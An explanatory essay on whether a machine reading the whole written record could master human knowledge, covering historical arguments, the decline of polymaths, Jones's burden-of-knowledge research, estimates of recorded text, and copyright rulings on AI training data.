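# Could a machine that reads everything master all human knowledge?

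## What is the argument that a machine could read its way to all human knowledge?

Some computer scientists, philosophers and inventors have argued that a machine able to read with understanding could learn everything people have written down, and would then know more than any person. The argument has been in print since at least the 1990s, and a forerunner appeared in 1962. For most of that time no program could read with understanding, so the argument was a forecast. It became a practical question once companies began to build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text and answer questions on medicine, law and physics.

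The argument is about recorded knowledge, meaning what people have set down in text, tables, figures and databases, whether or not it is public or digitised. It has four premises.

1. People have recorded most of what they know.
2. A machine can get hold of the record.
3. A machine can read the record with understanding. That is, it can turn text into knowledge that a program can use to answer questions and draw conclusions.
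4. A machine's reading speed and memory do not have a person's limits.

Supporters of the argument conclude that one machine would know more about every field than any person does, and could do intellectual work that no person can.

The words "in every field" make the claim about knowledge much stronger than it looks, because a machine could know far more in total than any pharmacologist and still know less than she does about drugs. To surpass her in pharmacology, it needs to know what she knows, which it can learn by reading only if somebody has written it down. So recording most of what people know is not quite enough. If the unrecorded tenth of pharmacology is what makes her good at her job, the machine won't surpass her, however much it has read about other subjects.

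The claim about new intellectual work requires more than knowledge. Findings from two literatures lead to a new idea only if some reader knows both and notices that they bear on each other. One could accept that a machine knows more than everybody and still doubt that it would notice such connections.

The argument also has an unstated premise, that no person could do the same reading. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point, but the one about machines came from others.

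### The argument in its supporters' words

In 1995 the psychologist Robert Epstein made the case for his own field. He told Charles Platt of *Wired* that he could not properly cover the contents of 150 psychology journals even with "a flock of graduate students", but that a computer able to pass an unrestricted Turing test "could do it easily" and that it "would be trivial", according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass for a human being in a typed conversation. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* recounts that Epstein organised the first contest for the Loebner Prize, a public staging of the test, at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991.

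The students matter to the example because hiring more readers is the obvious answer to the limits of one person's reading. Suppose Epstein gives fifteen students ten journals each. Together they have read everything, but none of them has read more than ten journals, and whether anyone spots a contradiction between papers in different piles depends on who talks to whom. A single reader of all 150 would not have that problem. But Epstein's condition that the computer pass the Turing test is doubtful as a standard, because passing shows that a computer can talk as a person does, and most people who can hold a conversation cannot assess a psychology experiment.

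Four years later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had built a machine that read print aloud without understanding it, gave a much fuller statement of the argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He conceded that the computers of his day had a "quite limited" ability to extract knowledge from documents, but he expected that by the 2010s they would read on their own, "understanding and modeling what they have read". People could then have them read the world's books, magazines and scientific journals, and eventually the machines would collect knowledge for themselves in the physical world. His summary of 2029 includes the line "Computers have read all available human- and machine-generated literature and multimedia material." The word "available" leaves open how much of the record a machine can get.

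Kurzweil based his case mainly on hardware. He wrote that electronic circuits run at least a million times faster than neurons, and that computers can search billions of records in a fraction of a second and copy knowledge to one another, whereas people share knowledge slowly and badly. He conceded that raw capacity alone would not produce human flexibility and that software mattered equally. But he thought that, with these advantages, a machine that reached human-level intelligence would "necessarily roar past it". He also wrote that a computer can remember "billions or even trillions of facts perfectly". That is true of a database, where somebody has already put each fact in a labelled field, but a program that learns by reading may not remember what it read equally well.

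The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, gave the best-known short version of the argument in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He said that machines did not yet read with understanding, but that they would, and that very soon afterwards "machines will have read everything that the human race has ever written". His conclusion was more about decisions than knowledge. A program had recently beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, partly by looking further ahead than he could. Russell argued that machines with that foresight and more information than any human has will make better decisions than people in the real world.

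In the questions after the talk, Russell himself said that books are "very biased in the evidence they contain" because they dwell on kings, princes and other elites. He thought a well-designed machine would learn to allow for this. Still, a machine that read everything would have only what people chose to write about, which is a lopsided sample of what happened.

Russell expanded on this argument in an interview with the writer Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence*. He said that a machine that could read could read essentially every book ever written, while no person can read even a tiny fraction of them. He therefore doubted that there would ever be a moment when machines and people were equal. A machine would surpass people on some dimensions while remaining "fairly stunted" on others. For example, a general-purpose system might read everything anyone has ever known about canine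 medicine and use it to diagnose a sick dog.

### Reading first or understanding first

In both Kurzweil's and Russell's accounts, somebody first builds a machine that can understand what it reads, and the machine then reads everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same order to argue that progress might be very sudden. In a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considered how fast a machine of human-level intelligence might become far more intelligent than people. One reason to expect speed is "content overhang". An overhang is a resource that has accumulated before anyone can use it, in this case the world's writing. A machine that had just reached human level, and could read very fast, could take in all of it in a short time.

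In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant raised what looks in hindsight like the right objection. They asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have already read most of the internet while learning to read. Builders will use every easy source of improvement as they bring a machine up to human level, and text is one of the easiest. Another participant replied that perhaps a machine below human level cannot read at all, so it could not learn from text until some sudden advance made reading possible. But the same participant conceded that one would then have to explain the sudden advance.

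Language models turned out to be much closer to what the objector described. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. It starts out incompetent and becomes competent by reading its library.

The program predicts a piece of text called a token, which is on average about three quarters of an English word. The program contains a neural network, which Russell described to Ford as a complicated circuit with many layers and adjustable connection strengths. Training sets these strengths, which are called the model's parameters.

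Suppose the training corpus, the text from which the model learns, contains the sentence "Aspirin lowers the risk of heart attack". Given the words up to "of", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave "heart" a probability of 20 per cent, the error is about 1.6, and if it gave 50 per cent, the error is about 0.7. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the process continues through the rest of the corpus, which for a large model contains trillions of tokens.

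This differs in one important way from the kind of learning Russell explained to Ford, in which people label each example, such as a photograph of a Dalmatian or a bowl of cherries. A language model needs no such labels at this stage, because the next token is the label. It can therefore learn from any text, which made it practical to train on a sizeable part of the written record. Training produces a set of parameters shaped by the documents, not a stored collection of them. Much of what the documents contained can be recovered from those parameters, though not all of it and not always correctly.

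A model can also look things up, which is called retrieval. A search program finds documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This is roughly like taking an open-book exam instead of a closed-book one. Retrieval makes the argument easier to defend in one respect, because the machine no longer has to remember everything it has read, but it still has to find the right documents and understand them.

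Russell told Ford that understanding language and then reasoning with the result was a breakthrough that "still needs to happen", and that such breakthroughs had nothing to do with larger datasets or faster machines. Both have in fact contributed a great deal to what language models can now do. It is harder to say whether those abilities amount to understanding in Russell's sense. He proposed testing for it by having a machine read a chemistry textbook and solve real exam problems "for the right reasons", showing the derivations, and then do the same with physics and biology.

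### A large memory with modest intelligence

In 1962, the British mathematician I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines had a library's contents but little understanding of them. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he mostly expected machines to become much more intelligent than that. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one that matched the baby Newton for a little more money. People would educate this machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would advance explosively. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. Such machines would communicate so much faster than a human committee that it might be "a matter of definition" whether there were several of them or one.

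But Good admitted that he might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines suited to work needing "only a modicum of intelligence combined with an immense store". He thought even these machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards". Still, he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence would not be limited in this way.

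An editor of the volume added a note to Good's essay raising a different doubt. In some very difficult fields, human scientists might keep an advantage because they get clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language". The editor had psychical research in mind, a poor example, but the worry applies equally to what a surgeon learns by touch or a cheesemaker by smell. The doubt is about whether the record is complete, so making the reader more intelligent would not resolve it.

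Good's lesser machine is a useful test of the argument because it would, in an ordinary sense, "know" an enormous amount without necessarily having mastered any of it. From here on, mastery means four abilities together: recalling what people have recorded, understanding it, judging which of it is true, and using it. What doctors and pharmacologists know about aspirin shows that someone can have some of these abilities without the others.

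Recall is the easiest to picture. The usual dose of aspirin to prevent a second heart attack is 75 to 100 milligrams a day, while an adult with a headache takes several hundred milligrams at once. A pocket handbook contains both figures, and Good's immense store would too.

Understanding aspirin means knowing how it works well enough to answer questions the handbook leaves out. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that clump together to start a clot. Platelets have no nucleus and can't make a fresh supply of the enzyme, so it stays disabled for the rest of the platelet's life, about ten days. Someone who understands this can work out why one small tablet a day is enough, although the drug leaves the blood within hours, and why a surgeon who wants a patient's blood to clot normally may stop the aspirin about a week before the operation. Russell made much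 the same point to Ford with the example of a car mechanic, who finds the broken fan belt because he knows how cars work.

A reader needs judgement when findings conflict, as they did in two large, careful trials of aspirin. The Physicians' Health Study, an American trial of the 1980s, found that aspirin cut first heart attacks among male doctors by more than 40 per cent. ASPREE, a trial in healthy older people that reported in 2018, found that aspirin gave no clear protection against heart disease and increased serious bleeding. A reader who averaged the results, or simply believed the later one, would miss important differences between the trials. The participants differed in age, the doses differed, and in the decades between the trials smoking had declined and many more people had started taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. Both results may well be right for the people studied.

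Suppose a 61-year-old woman asks her doctor whether to take an aspirin every day. Her father died of a heart attack, and she once had a bleeding ulcer. To advise her, the doctor needs all of the above and also several facts that no journal contains, such as what else she is taking and how she feels about the risks of a heart attack and of bleeding. The doctor has to think to ask about these, and then give her an answer she can act on.

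Some of these abilities are much easier to test than others. Researchers compare systems with one another and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two hundred multiple-choice questions about aspirin would be an easy benchmark to create, and a score of 95 per cent would be good evidence of recall. It would be weaker evidence that the system could reason from aspirin's mechanism to an unfamiliar case, and very little evidence of how it would handle the woman with the ulcer. Russell presumably had something like this in mind when he specified that the chemistry problems should not be multiple choice.

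## Why has no one person mastered human knowledge for two centuries?

Norbert Wiener wrote in the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948) that since Leibniz there had "perhaps" been nobody with "a full command of all the intellectual activity of his day". Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher who invented calculus independently of Newton, died in 1716, more than three centuries ago. Two centuries is a more cautious figure because it allows for later candidates, such as Thomas Young (died 1829) and G. W. F. Hegel (died 1831).

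Wiener made the remark in passing and gave no evidence for it. He wrote "perhaps", which allows for somebody he had overlooked, and he did not say what would count as full command. His phrase "intellectual activity" also excludes most of what people knew in 1716 about farming, building ships and delivering babies.

Norbert Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* (1948) that science since Leibniz had become the work of specialists in ever narrower fields. The nineteenth century may have had no Leibniz, he wrote, but it had Gauss, Faraday and Darwin. By 1948 few scholars could call themselves simply mathematicians, physicists or biologists. An expert on beetles might know all the literature of his own field and think of the next subject as belonging to a colleague three doors down the corridor.

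Wiener thought this wasted a lot of work. Mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and neurophysiologists had explored some of the same problems from different sides, and each group had its own name for every idea. Some important work was done three or four times, while other work was delayed for lack of results that were already classics in a neighboring field. Hiring more specialists would not help, Wiener wrote, because ten physiologists who know no mathematics will get exactly as far as one on a physiological problem that is really mathematical. Adding a mathematician who knows no physiology doesn't help either, because neither can put the problem or the answer in terms the other can use.

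He favoured a remedy from his friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist then at Harvard Medical School, who wanted teams of specialists who each had a sound training in their neighbours' fields. The mathematician would have to be able to understand, criticise and suggest a physiological experiment, but not carry one out. The physiologist would have to see what a theorem meant for physiology and tell the mathematician what to look for, but he would not need to prove theorems.

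Wiener gave an example from his own work. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow studied how to aim anti-aircraft guns. Such control machinery relies on feedback, which means it measures the gap between where something is and where it should be, and uses that gap to correct the movement. If the correction is too abrupt, the machinery overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and can start swinging wildly. Wiener and Bigelow suspected that people also control their movements by feedback. They asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot and swing uncontrollably when they tried to pick up a pencil. He immediately said there was one, called purpose tremor, which doctors often find in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Somebody had to know enough about both engineering and medicine to ask the question, even though engineers already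 knew about the swinging and doctors about the tremor.

### The last person to know everything

Thomas Young was an English physician who demonstrated the interference of light, studied how the eye sees, and made early progress in deciphering the hieroglyphs on the Rosetta Stone. Andrew Robinson called his 2006 biography of Young *The Last Man Who Knew Everything*. The philosopher Tom Rockmore has said that Hegel was perhaps the last person to know "everything of value that was known during his lifetime".

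Young and Hegel were born three years apart and died two years apart, and comparing them weakens the claim made for each. Light was one of Young's best subjects, but Hegel rejected Newton's theory of colour and sided with the poet Goethe, whose theory physicists did not accept. Hegel knew everything "of value" only if the physics he got wrong had no value. Young is not known for any command of German philosophy. All three candidates were also Europeans, and full command of the intellectual activity of their day would have included what scholars were writing in Chinese and Sanskrit.

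Leibniz probably has the best claim to have mastered human knowledge. He worked on mathematics, logic, law, history and theology, designed a calculating machine and ran a duke's library. But American Libraries, a magazine for librarians, quotes his complaint about "that horrible mass of books which keeps on growing", which suggests that he had not read them all.

Even two centuries ago, no one had mastered all human knowledge for a very long time. In *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* (2003), the historian Ann Blair traced complaints about the number of books back through the centuries. In 1545 Conrad Gesner, who was trying to catalogue all known books, wrote of their "confusing and harmful abundance". In 1255 the friar Vincent of Beauvais explained that he had compiled a huge digest because of "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness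 of memory". In her book *Too Much to Know* (2011), Blair found scholars complaining of too many books even in antiquity.

Scholars coped by not reading everything. Blair describes how they read books in parts, improved the printers' indexes, paid assistants to take notes, and shared out the reading among members of a literary society. Vincent Placcius, a professor in Hamburg, described a cabinet with rows of labelled hooks, on which a scholar could hang slips of paper by topic and rearrange them. Leibniz, who had the same trouble with memory as everybody else, reportedly ordered one.

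Blair tells a story that gives reason to doubt reputations for great learning. The librarian Gabriel Naudé described a respected scholar who owned fifty dictionaries and copied more than a page about a difficult word from one of them. The scholar boasted to a friend that readers would think it had taken him over two days. Book reviews were another short cut. Delbourgo (2011), reviewing Blair's book, calls the review a late seventeenth-century invention for knowing about a book, or claiming to, without reading it. He says the Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller claimed to have written 9,000 reviews in 31 years. That is about four every five days, and it is hard to believe Haller read all those books from beginning to end.

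Still, the number of books is a poor measure of how much there was to know, because many were dictionaries, digests and collections of quotations compiled from other books. Somebody in 1700 could have known the main works and open problems of every field that European scholars recognised after reading only a small fraction of what was in print. Wiener could well be right about Leibniz if he meant this kind of command. If he meant having read and remembered everything on record, anyone who ever managed it lived long before Leibniz.

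### A lifetime's reading

A person who read for eight hours a day, every day for 60 years, would get through roughly 31,000 books. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the person would read about 114,000 words a day, 42 million a year and 2.5 billion in 60 years. The book total assumes an average of 80,000 words a book.

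Reading faster doesn't change this conclusion much. Education Progress, a website on education research, puts most adults between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives lifetime totals of 1.8 to 3.2 billion words. It puts the fastest reading at no more than 800 words a minute, even with the print at an ideal size. Keeping that up for 60 years would give 8.4 billion words.

In the early eighteenth century, our imaginary reader could have read every book in a large private library. Blair, citing the historian Peter Burke among others, reports that a typical French royal magistrate owned about 60 books in the late fifteenth century, Montaigne owned about 1,000 a hundred years later, and Montesquieu owned over 3,000 in the early eighteenth century. At 80,000 words each, 3,000 books would take our reader under six years.

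The journals of a single modern subject, however, can publish more than one person can read. If each of Epstein's 150 psychology journals printed 60 articles a year of 8,000 words each, a year's issues would contain 72 million words and take about 21 months to read. A training corpus of a trillion tokens, which is small for a large language model, is about 750 billion words and would take 300 of these lifetimes to read.

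All these figures overestimate how much a person could learn by reading. The average of 238 words a minute is for ordinary prose, and nobody can understand a topology proof at that speed. The calculation also leaves no time for exercises, experiments or rereading, and assumes that the reader forgets nothing.

### The burden of knowledge

To do good research, a person has to know enough about a problem to add something new, but doesn't have to read everything. The economist Benjamin Jones studied how hard it has become to learn enough in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008).

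Jones starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate. Each discovery adds to what the next generation must learn before it can make its own. Newton said that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones replies that one must first climb up their backs, which takes longer when the giants are taller. People can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by studying something narrower, which makes them depend on colleagues.

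The microprocessor is Jones's example of that dependence. Ted Hoff had the original idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones also built a mathematical model, and one part of it explains how people can become better educated and narrower at the same time. Let D be the amount of knowledge that inventions in some area depend on, and let L be the amount that one inventor learns. The inventor then covers a share of the area equal to

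b = L / D

and an invention that needs the whole of D needs at least 1/b people, rounded up. Suppose inventors in one generation learn 40 per cent of what their area requires. They need teams of three. By the next generation D has doubled, and inventors have responded by learning half as much again as their predecessors did. Each of them now covers only 30 per cent of the area, so they need teams of four.

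To test the idea, Jones used records of 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35 per cent over the period, from 1.73 to 2.33. It rose in all 36 technological categories he looked at.

He measured specialisation by how often inventors changed fields between one patent and the next. He counted only people who had invented alone, because an inventor with a team can enter a new field by relying on a colleague who knows it. Between 1975 and 1993 the chance of a change fell by about 6 per cent a decade. The average chance was about 54 per cent, so this was a fall of roughly three percentage points a decade.

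The data on age are weaker. Patents do not give inventors' ages, so Jones used names and postcodes to match about 56,000 inventors to a public website of birthdays. Inventors gave postcodes only on patents they had not yet assigned to an employer or anyone else, so the sample leans towards people who at some point worked independently. Among those who first appeared in the records after 1985, between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years a decade. The trend changed little when Jones controlled for the differences he could observe. He found a similar trend over a longer period among Nobel Prize winners, whose age when they did their great work rose by almost six years a century.

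Jones found that the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every category, whether the patents were for organic chemicals or furniture, although one might expect inventors to start later in fields where they have more to learn. Team size did differ, averaging 2.91 inventors on drug patents and 1.41 on amusement devices. Jones explains this by people's choice of career. If a field demands more learning for the same reward, fewer people enter it, and the lack of competition raises the rewards for those who do. In his model, this continues until inventors in every field choose the same amount of education, with those in deeper fields learning a smaller share of their field. This is plausible, but Jones built the model to account for these findings, so its fit with them is not an independent test.

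Academic research has also shifted towards teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, a 2007 paper by Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, found that co-authorship had risen since the 1950s in virtually every field of science, engineering and social science.

Teams may have grown for other reasons. Cheap flights and email make it easier to work with people far away, and researchers under pressure to publish may put more names on each paper. Jones accepts that any single piece of his evidence could have another explanation, and relies on the combination. Email might explain bigger teams, but it doesn't explain why people who invent alone move between fields less often. And if there were no more to learn than before, people who studied for longer should know about more fields, but Jones found that they worked in fewer.

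Jones's claim about economic growth is more controversial. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), a technology writer, quotes an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growth constant. He offers the burden of knowledge as one possible explanation. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, disputes this. It suggests that new ideas may be facing more obstacles on the way to becoming products and buildings, or that badly designed scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money. Either could be true without making it easier for one person to master several fields, and Jones's evidence that individuals are becoming narrower does not depend on why growth has not kept up with research spending.

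Jones mentions ways the burden might become lighter. A scientific revolution can simplify a subject, as when Copernicus's successors freed astronomers from learning Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles. Better teaching could also let people learn faster, though Jones expects that to run into physiological limits. Even a small improvement of either kind could help a student reach the edge of one field, but producing another Leibniz would require improvements in every field at once.

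### Knowledge spread over many people

One can reply that this matters little, because no one person has ever needed to hold all human knowledge. Hoff, Mazor and Faggin made a microprocessor without any one person needing to know everything about microprocessors. A university holds far more knowledge than any of its professors, and its library holds more still. On this view, a machine should be compared with a team of experts rather than with one person.

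This is a good reply when it comes to recall. A community can usually find an answer that is on record if it is clear who would know it. For example, when the 61-year-old woman asks her doctor about aspirin, he may not know the latest evidence on bleeding ulcers, but he knows that ulcers matter here and that a gastroenterologist could tell him more.

A library helps less with the other parts of mastery, since two of its books can contradict each other for a century without anybody noticing. A team can notice, but only if the right people talk to each other, as with Epstein's students. If ten people divide a subject equally, with no overlap, and a problem can be solved by combining two findings from anywhere in it, the chance that one person knows both is one in ten. With a hundred people, it is one in a hundred. Otherwise, somebody has to mention a finding to a colleague without knowing why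 it would matter to them.

Wiener and Rosenblueth's answer was for specialists to have overlapping knowledge. This worked for them, but Jones's model leaves out the extra learning it requires. In the model, people form teams and work together without difficulty, and each member can know a separate part of the subject. Wiener's mathematician and physiologist would make no progress if each knew only their own subject. Each must also learn a good deal of the other's, but Jones's patent data suggest that inventors have become more specialized, even though they start inventing later.

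## How much human knowledge is recorded, and how much of it can a machine get?

A machine that had read every field wouldn't need a team of specialists with overlapping knowledge. But it can read only what people have recorded, and only the part of that record its developers can get. Nobody has measured the whole record. There are reasonable estimates for books and the public web, but estimates for archives and secrets are little more than guesses.

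### Books and papers

Google counted 129,864,880 books in the world in 2010, when it was trying to digitise them all. According to Taycher (2010), in *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*, the company collected nearly a billion catalogue records from libraries and commercial suppliers and merged those that seemed to describe the same item, which left about 210 million. It then removed maps, recordings, microfilm, bound periodicals, government documents and other items it did not count as books.

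That number is much less exact than it looks. Laboratorium's *GBS* (2010), a blog post about the count, mentions doubts from linguists and librarians. Google counted every edition of *Hamlet* separately, and the hardback and paperback of one text as two books, so there were fewer than 130 million different texts. But publishers have released sixteen years of new books since then.

If books average 80,000 words, as I assumed for the lifetime reader, 130 million of them would contain about 10 trillion words, or 14 trillion tokens. This estimate may be too low. Institutional Books, a collection of nearly a million old, out-of-copyright volumes that Harvard's library released in 2025, contains about 242 billion tokens. That is more than twice as many tokens per volume as I assumed, and at that length the 130 million books would contain about 32 trillion tokens.

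Research papers add less text than one might expect. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, lists more than 200 million works, which would contain about 1.3 trillion tokens if they average 5,000 words each. PubMed, the American government's index of medicine and biology, has more than 35 million records and adds over a million a year. Someone who read one paper an hour for eight hours a day would finish fewer than 3,000 a year.

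### The web

The public web contains far more text than all of these together. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is very wide mainly because the size of Google's index is so uncertain.

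They also estimated that the whole internet, including pages that search engines can't reach, contains 3,100 trillion tokens of text, and that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion in 2024 alone. That year's text is at least five times as much as in all the books Google counted, even at the higher estimate of their length. Human knowledge didn't grow that much in a year. Most of what people type is chat, advertising, or repetition of what others have written, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much there is to know.

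### Databases and archives

Many scientific databases contain a great deal of information but hardly any prose. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast that laboratories would produce between 2 million and 40 million terabytes of genetic data a year by 2025. Even the low end is about a thousand times the size of all the text on the indexed web, which would fit into about 2,000 terabytes. But much of the genetic data is repetitive, because any two people's genomes are nearly identical.

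Some databases also contain results that no person found. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the database for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. These predictions are useful, but a system that looks one up is not learning something that people had measured.

Retrieval works for databases too, so a language model can use one without having trained on it. Public databases are therefore among the easier parts of the record for a machine to get, provided it can identify the right database and interpret its columns.

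Archives are much harder for a machine to get. They hold letters, court files, ships' logs, hospital records and minutes of meetings, usually in a single copy. The US National Archives alone has more than ten billion pages of paper records. At 300 words a page, that is about 4 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of the lower estimate for all the world's books. Archivists have scanned only a small percentage of these pages. Historians can read the rest in person, but only a few boxes at a time.

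### What machines can't get

Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books, a bit under a third of the number Taycher had counted for the company. Other developers can't simply use Google's scans. They can buy and scan books that are still easy to find, but Taycher's count also included works that exist in only one or two copies, such as an obscure master's thesis in a university library. A developer would need the library's help to read those.

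The main obstacle with journals is the paywall. A machine can usually read a paper's abstract, since PubMed and the publishers make most abstracts free, but it may not be able to read the full text. Access to the full text matters more for judging a claim than for recalling it. The abstract of an aspirin trial gives the main result, but often only the full text includes the details that explain why another trial got a different result, such as whom the researchers excluded and how many people stopped taking their tablets.

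Publishers have started to sell AI developers access to paywalled work. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, agreed to let Microsoft use its content for AI. But a developer who wanted all the paywalled literature would need agreements with every large publisher and many small ones, any of which could refuse.

Private messages and closed platforms contain even more text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a thousand trillion tokens. They doubt that anyone will train a model on all of it, because this would badly violate people's privacy and competing companies control different parts of it. Platform owners do use some of their own data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists public posts from Instagram and Facebook among the training data for Meta's Llama 4 models.

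Secrets divide the record in much the same way. A drug company can let its own machine read its files on compounds that failed in the laboratory, but it won't show them to a competitor's machine. Intelligence agencies can do the same with their files. So even if machines between them read every secret file, no single machine would have read them all, and the knowledge would still be in separate piles, like those of Epstein's students.

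The amount of text available varies greatly between languages. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Norwegian corpus that its developers expanded from 25 billion to 88 billion tokens by adding news articles, broadcast transcripts, material from the national library and some text in Sámi, the language of the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. This is small for a modern model, even though Norway is rich, almost everybody there can read, and its library has digitised a lot. The developers could use only text they had permission for, so the corpus doesn't include everything written in Norwegian. But most of the world's several thousand languages have far less writing than Norwegian. A machine can learn chemistry from English texts, but it has to be able to read Sámi to learn about a local land dispute recorded only in that language.

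Finally, a machine may have a document and still miss part of what is in it. Software that turns a scan into text can read "modern" as "modem", and older type and handwriting cause many more errors. It can also put a number in the wrong column. A graph of how many patients survived in each month of a trial may contain results that appear nowhere in the text. Many newer models can read images directly, which helps, but estimating a value from a curve is less accurate than having the number. In their estimates, Villalobos and colleagues treated an image as equivalent to about 30 tokens. That may be fair for a holiday photograph, but it is far too few to record the data in a detailed graph.

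### Copyright and the courts

Developers got most of their text by copying web pages, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. Books were harder to get, and some developers took them from pirate websites. Several American lawsuits have been about whether that was legal, and whether training on copyrighted work is legal at all. The answer depends on fair use, a rule that lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it.

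The best-known case is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company that makes Claude in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on their books was fair use. But The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that he also found Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", whether or not it used them for training.

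Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup ruled that this was fair use too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). This is probably the most important part of the ruling for a machine meant to read everything, because it offers a legal way to get any book that is for sale.

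Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, and another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. At that rate, all 130 million books in Google's count would cost $390 billion. But a developer that buys its books pays only the ordinary price of each copy, plus the cost of scanning it.

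Other courts might disagree with Alsup, since one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him. But he warned that authors might win a better-argued case by showing that a model's output floods the market for their books (The Legal 500, *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling*, 2026). The large combined case against OpenAI and Microsoft is still undecided.

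The first American appeals court to rule on the question sided with the copyright owner. The media company Thomson Reuters publishes Westlaw, a legal database in which editors summarise the points of law in each judgment. After Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw's content to a start-up called ROSS Intelligence, ROSS trained a competing search engine on material made from thousands of the summaries. On 29 September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use.

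Two of the court's reasons could matter to other developers. First, ROSS could have trained on the judgments themselves, which are free, but chose the summaries because that was easier. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reply: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Second, the court found that ROSS had harmed a growing market for licensing such summaries as training data. If other courts agree, every licence a publisher sells will make it harder for the next developer to claim fair use. But ROSS's program only found existing passages, and Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the court left open whether the same reasoning applies to programs that write new text.

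Copyright protects how an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves, so it is a weaker barrier to knowledge than these disputes suggest. If a machine can't read one textbook, it can still learn from another what dose of aspirin helps prevent a second heart attack. Copyright keeps a machine from knowledge mainly when only one publication contains it, which is common for research papers and rare for textbooks.

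### How much machines have read

The largest published training total seems to be 48 trillion tokens, for a 2026 model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5* gives this figure for all stages of training, which included images and sound as well as text. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, also of mixed kinds. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports 36 trillion for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the larger of two models from another Chinese developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish totals for their leading models, which may well have been trained on more.

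The figures are only roughly comparable, because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for a model that works in English and Korean, and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of several other common methods. Repeated text also makes the figures harder to compare. Our World in Data (2026) defines the size of a training dataset as the number of distinct items in it, but a developer's training total may count some documents two or three times.

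DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words, which would take roughly 10,000 lifetimes to read at eight hours a day. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that a person of college age has come across about 350 million words, spoken and written. DeepSeek's corpus is about 70,000 times as large.

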